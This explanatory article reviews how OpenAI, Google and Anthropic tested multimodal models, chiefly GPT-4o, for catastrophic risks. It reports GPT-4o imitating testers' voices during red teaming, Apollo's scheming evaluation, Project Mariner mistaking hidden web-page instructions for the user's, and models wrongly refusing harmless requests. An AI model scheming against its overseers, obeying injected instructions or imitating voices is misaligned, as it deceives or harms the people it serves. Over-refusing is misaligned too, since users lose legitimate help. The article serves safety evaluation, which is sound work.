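OpenAI spent far less time on its tests for catastrophic risk. Testers completed them in one week before the May launch, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet the launch date. A representative of the team responsible said a week had been enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and had agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested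 version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

Delaying GPT-4o's voice mode gave OpenAI more time to study risks specific to speech. It did not give OpenAI more time to test for hacking or biology risks before release, because the text version, which could have helped users with either, was already public. Two independent organizations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o only after the May text release, so their findings could have influenced only the release of the voice mode.

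### Which hazards did OpenAI test only in text?

The table lists the main tests for catastrophic risk, including the two outside assessments.

| Risk | Test | Modality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions | Text | Low risk |
| Biological threats | Questions for experts and novices, with or without GPT-4o's help | Text | Low risk |
| Autonomy | Tasks such as setting up a language model on a rented server | Text | Low risk |
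| Autonomy (METR) | 77 long computer tasks | Text | No significant increase over GPT-4 |
| Scheming (Apollo Research) | 14 tasks on reasoning about itself and others | Text | Catastrophic scheming unlikely |
| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots | Text | Medium risk, marginally |
| Persuasion | Audio clips and conversations | Speech | Low risk |

Scheming here means that a model games the people or systems overseeing it to reach a goal. A footnote in the card describes most of the tests, including the outside ones, as focused on "text and vision". However, OpenAI introduces its own hazard tests as evaluations of text capabilities, and its descriptions of the hacking, biology and autonomy tasks don't mention images.

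Text was a natural choice for testing hacking because GPT-4o worked in a version of Linux without a graphical screen, where commands, code and results are all text. Audio input would have helped little. With ten attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school problems, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. Screenshots became more relevant later in 2024, when models such as Claude began operating ordinary programs by clicking and typing.

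One of METR's tasks did involve sound. The agent had to train a classifier to recognize monkey calls, a job that would take an expert almost 16 hours. But the version of GPT-4o available at the time could not accept audio, so it had to process the recordings as files, with code. A good result would have demonstrated programming skill and nothing about hearing. (The PDF version of OpenAI's card gives 86 tasks, but METR itself counts 77.)

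The choice to test with text matters most for biology. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research version trained not to refuse. It also ran an automated test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and GPT-4o's most common answer out of ten was right 69% of the time. But people in a laboratory often have to judge what went wrong by looking. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret images of contaminated bacterial cultures and identify some protein families from a picture of their structure, though it was unreliable at this and often misread scientific terms. Image input probably still made the model somewhat more useful in a laboratory, but a written test can't measure by how much.

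### Risks that exist only in sound

Text-only tests cannot detect some of the risks that GPT-4o's voice output introduced. During red teaming, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages produced when a user coughs or talks to the model while driving. People found the fault by using the product. Clean synthetic recordings probably would not have revealed it, because they contain no coughs or road noise.

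OpenAI's main safeguard was a separate program that compares the model's voice with the approved one during each reply and ends the conversation if they don't match. In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, where

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

That figure depends heavily on how many of the test clips contained a wrong voice. If half did, a precision of 96% means that the program raised 4 false alarms for every 96 normal clips, or about 4%. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the program would end that conversation and about 42 harmless ones. OpenAI doesn't give the mix of clips, so the true false alarm rate may be much lower, but it acknowledged that the safeguard might disconnect too many conversations in languages other than English.

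Other tests compared an early version of the model with the released one.

| Behavior | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the source of a famous quotation when asked who is speaking | 70% | 83% |
| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The first two rows need to be read together, because a model that refused every request would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. Additional training improved both scores. The released model still refused 17% of the requests it should have answered. Those refusals are an inconvenience, but a failure in the first row could expose someone's identity.

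In the third row, the right response depends on the trait. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to estimate a speaker's intelligence, which a recording can't establish, but it was allowed to describe an accent cautiously. It got about one in six of these requests wrong. For a company screening job applicants by phone, this would be a more worrying weakness than the rare voice imitation.

OpenAI did not measure every risk it noticed. Some early testers used language that suggested an emotional bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought a humanlike voice might strengthen such bonds and planned further study. Such a bond may take weeks to form, and a test made of separate prompts would miss it.

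### Does refusing in text mean refusing in speech?

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o refused harmful requests as reliably in speech as in text. It converted its written safety tests to speech, as it had done with its capability tests, and scored transcripts of the replies. The two versions of the GPT-4o system card, both dated August 8, give different results.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe, PDF version | 95% | 93% |
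| Replies that were not unsafe, web version | 99% | 100% |
| Harmless requests not refused, PDF version | 81% | 82% |
| Harmless requests not refused, web version | 89% | 91% |

In both versions, the results for speech and text are within two points of each other, so OpenAI concluded that its safety training for text had carried over to audio. The web version also gives results for six severe categories, including self-harm and extremism, and speech did at least as well as text in all of them.

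The absolute level of safety is harder to establish. In the PDF, 7% of the spoken replies were unsafe, but in the web version the share is near zero. The tables also don't give the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, the PDF's two-point gap between text and speech would have a margin of error of about three points and could easily be due to chance. With 5,000, the margin would be less than one point, and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

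The refusal test used clear recordings of complete requests, so its results don't cover noisy audio or interruptions. OpenAI's own testers had noticed that the model's safeguards seemed less reliable with poor sound quality, background noise, echoes or interruptions during a reply. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no rates. These conditions are common in ordinary use, since people routinely talk to voice assistants in kitchens, cars and busy streets, and interrupt as they would in normal conversation.

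Accents seem to be less of a concern. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's safety behavior did not differ across the voices from its accent tests, which were preset or imitated and all spoke English.

Scoring transcripts also missed tone of voice, so a reply with harmless words would pass even if it sounded threatening or seductive. OpenAI's filters for erotic and violent content worked on transcripts too. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't designed the filters to cover sounds other than speech, although GPT-4o seemed to refuse most requests for sound effects.

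The evidence supports only the claim that GPT-4o refused requests about as consistently in clean English speech as in text. To test whether this holds in real calls, OpenAI could have had people record the same requests in noisy places and interrupt some of the replies, then compared the results with those from clean audio.

### Political persuasion by voice

The persuasion study was OpenAI's most direct test of a catastrophic risk in speech. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either listened to a recording of GPT-4o or a person, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI measured how much each clip or conversation changed participants' hypothetical party preferences, then measured them again a week later.

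| | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human's | GPT-4o, one week later | Human, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% | 1.19% |
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.82% | 1.78% |

People were more persuasive in conversation than in a recording, but GPT-4o was not. People may have been better at noticing which arguments worked. For both human and AI speakers, most of the effect disappeared within a week.

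The results are probably less precise than they look. If OpenAI divided the participants evenly among the four groups and one control group, each had about 760 people. The difference between two such groups, each split roughly evenly between the parties, would have a margin of error of about five points, and the gaps between GPT-4o and humans were only 1.7 and 3.1 points. Asking everyone about their preferences before and after would have reduced the uncertainty, but the safest reading is that GPT-4o was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

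The two risk ratings also don't show that GPT-4o was more persuasive in writing than in speech, because the studies behind them used different human comparisons and measured different outcomes. In the text study, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers and asked about political issues, instead of party preferences as in the voice study. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, which was just enough for a medium rating.

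Measuring the effect per person also leaves out cost. At OpenAI's initial API price for audio, a ten-minute conversation with each side speaking half the time would have cost about $1.50, and a campaign could have run thousands at once. An AI caller that is 65% as persuasive as a human volunteer might be more useful to a campaign than the volunteer. In OpenAI's study, however, the effect faded so quickly that a campaign would have had to call just before people voted.

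### What Google and Anthropic reported

OpenAI published more about speech than Google did in its December 2024 announcement of Gemini 2.0. Pichai and his colleagues wrote there that the new modalities increased the complexity of potential outputs, and they promised to "continue to evaluate and train the model across image and audio input and output", but they gave no results. Google did limit the new speech and image output to early partners, which reduced the number of people exposed to any fault.

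Google also described precautions for new inputs. Project Mariner, a prototype that operated a web browser, could mistake instructions hidden in a web page for the user's. Google was training Mariner to prioritize the user's instructions, and the prototype asked the user to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases. Google worried that users of Project Astra, an assistant that could use a phone's camera, might accidentally reveal private information, and let them delete their sessions. These measures are sensible, but readers couldn't tell from the announcement how often they worked.

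Anthropic's Claude models accepted images in 2024 but returned only text, so voice imitation was not a concern. The *Claude 3 Model Card* reports tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks on a version of Claude 3 Opus that refused less often than the public one. The five autonomy tasks were all programming jobs, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Anthropic would have treated passing at least half of the tasks as a warning sign. Claude 3 Opus passed fewer than half.

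Anthropic also measured refusals with WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and XSTest, a set of about 200 harmless written prompts that can sound dangerous. Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the XSTest prompts, while Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. In June 2024, Anthropic used the same two datasets to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made fewer incorrect refusals and more correct ones than Claude 3 Opus.

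Safety results from written prompts can't be carried over to images, because a picture can change what the same words mean. "How do I make this?" is an innocent question about a photo of a cake, but it might not be about a photo of a weapon. A model has to judge the words and the picture together, which a written prompt alone doesn't test.

### The case for reusing written tests

Developers have good practical reasons to start with text. They already have large sets of written safety tests and the software to score them, and converting the tests to speech gave OpenAI many more evaluations than it could have written from scratch. Using identical requests also makes it easier to compare text with speech, because if a model refuses a written request and answers the spoken version, the difference must come from the speech or from chance.

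The case for relying on written tests is stronger for dangerous knowledge. Adding speech to a model doesn't teach it any chemistry, and GPT-4o's spoken answers on Big Bench Audio were much less accurate than its written ones. A written hazard test is therefore likely to overestimate what a voice model can do, which is safer than underestimating it. The same reasoning applies to the voice system OpenAI uses in 2026, which passes difficult questions to a separate model. A written test of that model directly measures the source of most answers to difficult questions.

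The argument fails for images. A user could type a spoken question instead, but a photograph can contain details that a beginner wouldn't know how to describe, so a written test may underestimate how much the model can help. The argument also fails for safeguards, because a model can have the same knowledge in two modalities but withhold it less consistently in one. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's medical knowledge only in writing and said further work was needed to find out whether those scores would carry over to audio.

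A later study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), supports the reply. Its 26 red teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and 17 people rated the 2,904 responses from four models. The prompts succeeded considerably more often on some models than on others, and the paper concluded that good results in text don't guarantee safety with images. Developers therefore have to test whether images weaken a model's safeguards.

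Written tests are easiest to justify as a first check for dangerous knowledge, especially in a voice product. They are least adequate for models that accept photographs and for harms caused by the voice itself.

### Hazard tests with images

The Virology Capabilities Test was introduced in 2025 in response to the problem with images. Of its 279 questions, 172 (62%) require an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures practical knowledge that could be misused but does not show whether a model could guide someone through an attack.

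Developers can still run the benchmark as a written test by leaving out the questions with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 questions without images and warns that they do not apply to the full benchmark. That is a fair way to report them, but it omits the image questions, which were the new part of the test. Using fewer questions also increases the margin of error, which for a score near 50% is about 9 points with 107 questions and 6 points with all 279.

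Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes the Virology Capabilities Test among its evaluations. The test's name can refer to a set of 279 questions or a set of 107, so anyone comparing two developers' scores first has to check which set each used.

The 172 image questions also need a text-only baseline, like any other image benchmark. If the model's score dropped sharply without the images, that would indicate how much more help a person could get by sending it a photograph. OpenAI's 2024 biological tests did not establish this.

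Safeguards can also block harmless work with scientific images, as Claude Fable 5's filters did with most of the VIALS questions. The filters may have reacted to the wording, the pictures or both. For a biologist trying to read a gel, a blocked question is as unhelpful as a wrong answer. Developers therefore also need to test how often their filters block harmless requests that contain images.

### Does the EU ask for tests in every modality?

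The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", but not necessarily in every modality, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of risk.

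The Code doesn't specify which modalities are relevant to which risk, so companies must decide and report their assessment to the EU's AI Office. Two other provisions limit that choice. Tests must match how people are expected to use the model, and testers must get at least as much out of it as likely misusers would. The first provision is a strong reason to test voice assistants for manipulation in live conversation. The second is a reason to include images in biological tests of models that accept photos, because someone seeking help with an experiment could easily photograph it.

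Some of the risks OpenAI found in GPT-4o's voice are harder to place among the Code's four named risks. Identifying a stranger from a recording threatens privacy, which the Code mentions only as an example to consider. A company would have to test for it under this chapter only if it judged the danger systemic, meaning large enough to affect society or the EU market.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but OpenAI spent one week on GPT-4o in May 2024. The Code also requires companies to complete a full risk assessment before release, normally with qualified outside evaluators. METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after its text release. The Code allows exceptions, such as for a model no more dangerous than one already assessed.

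The European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be between 5 and 15. Companies may comply with the law in other ways instead. The rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026, as the date the Commission could begin enforcing them, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.
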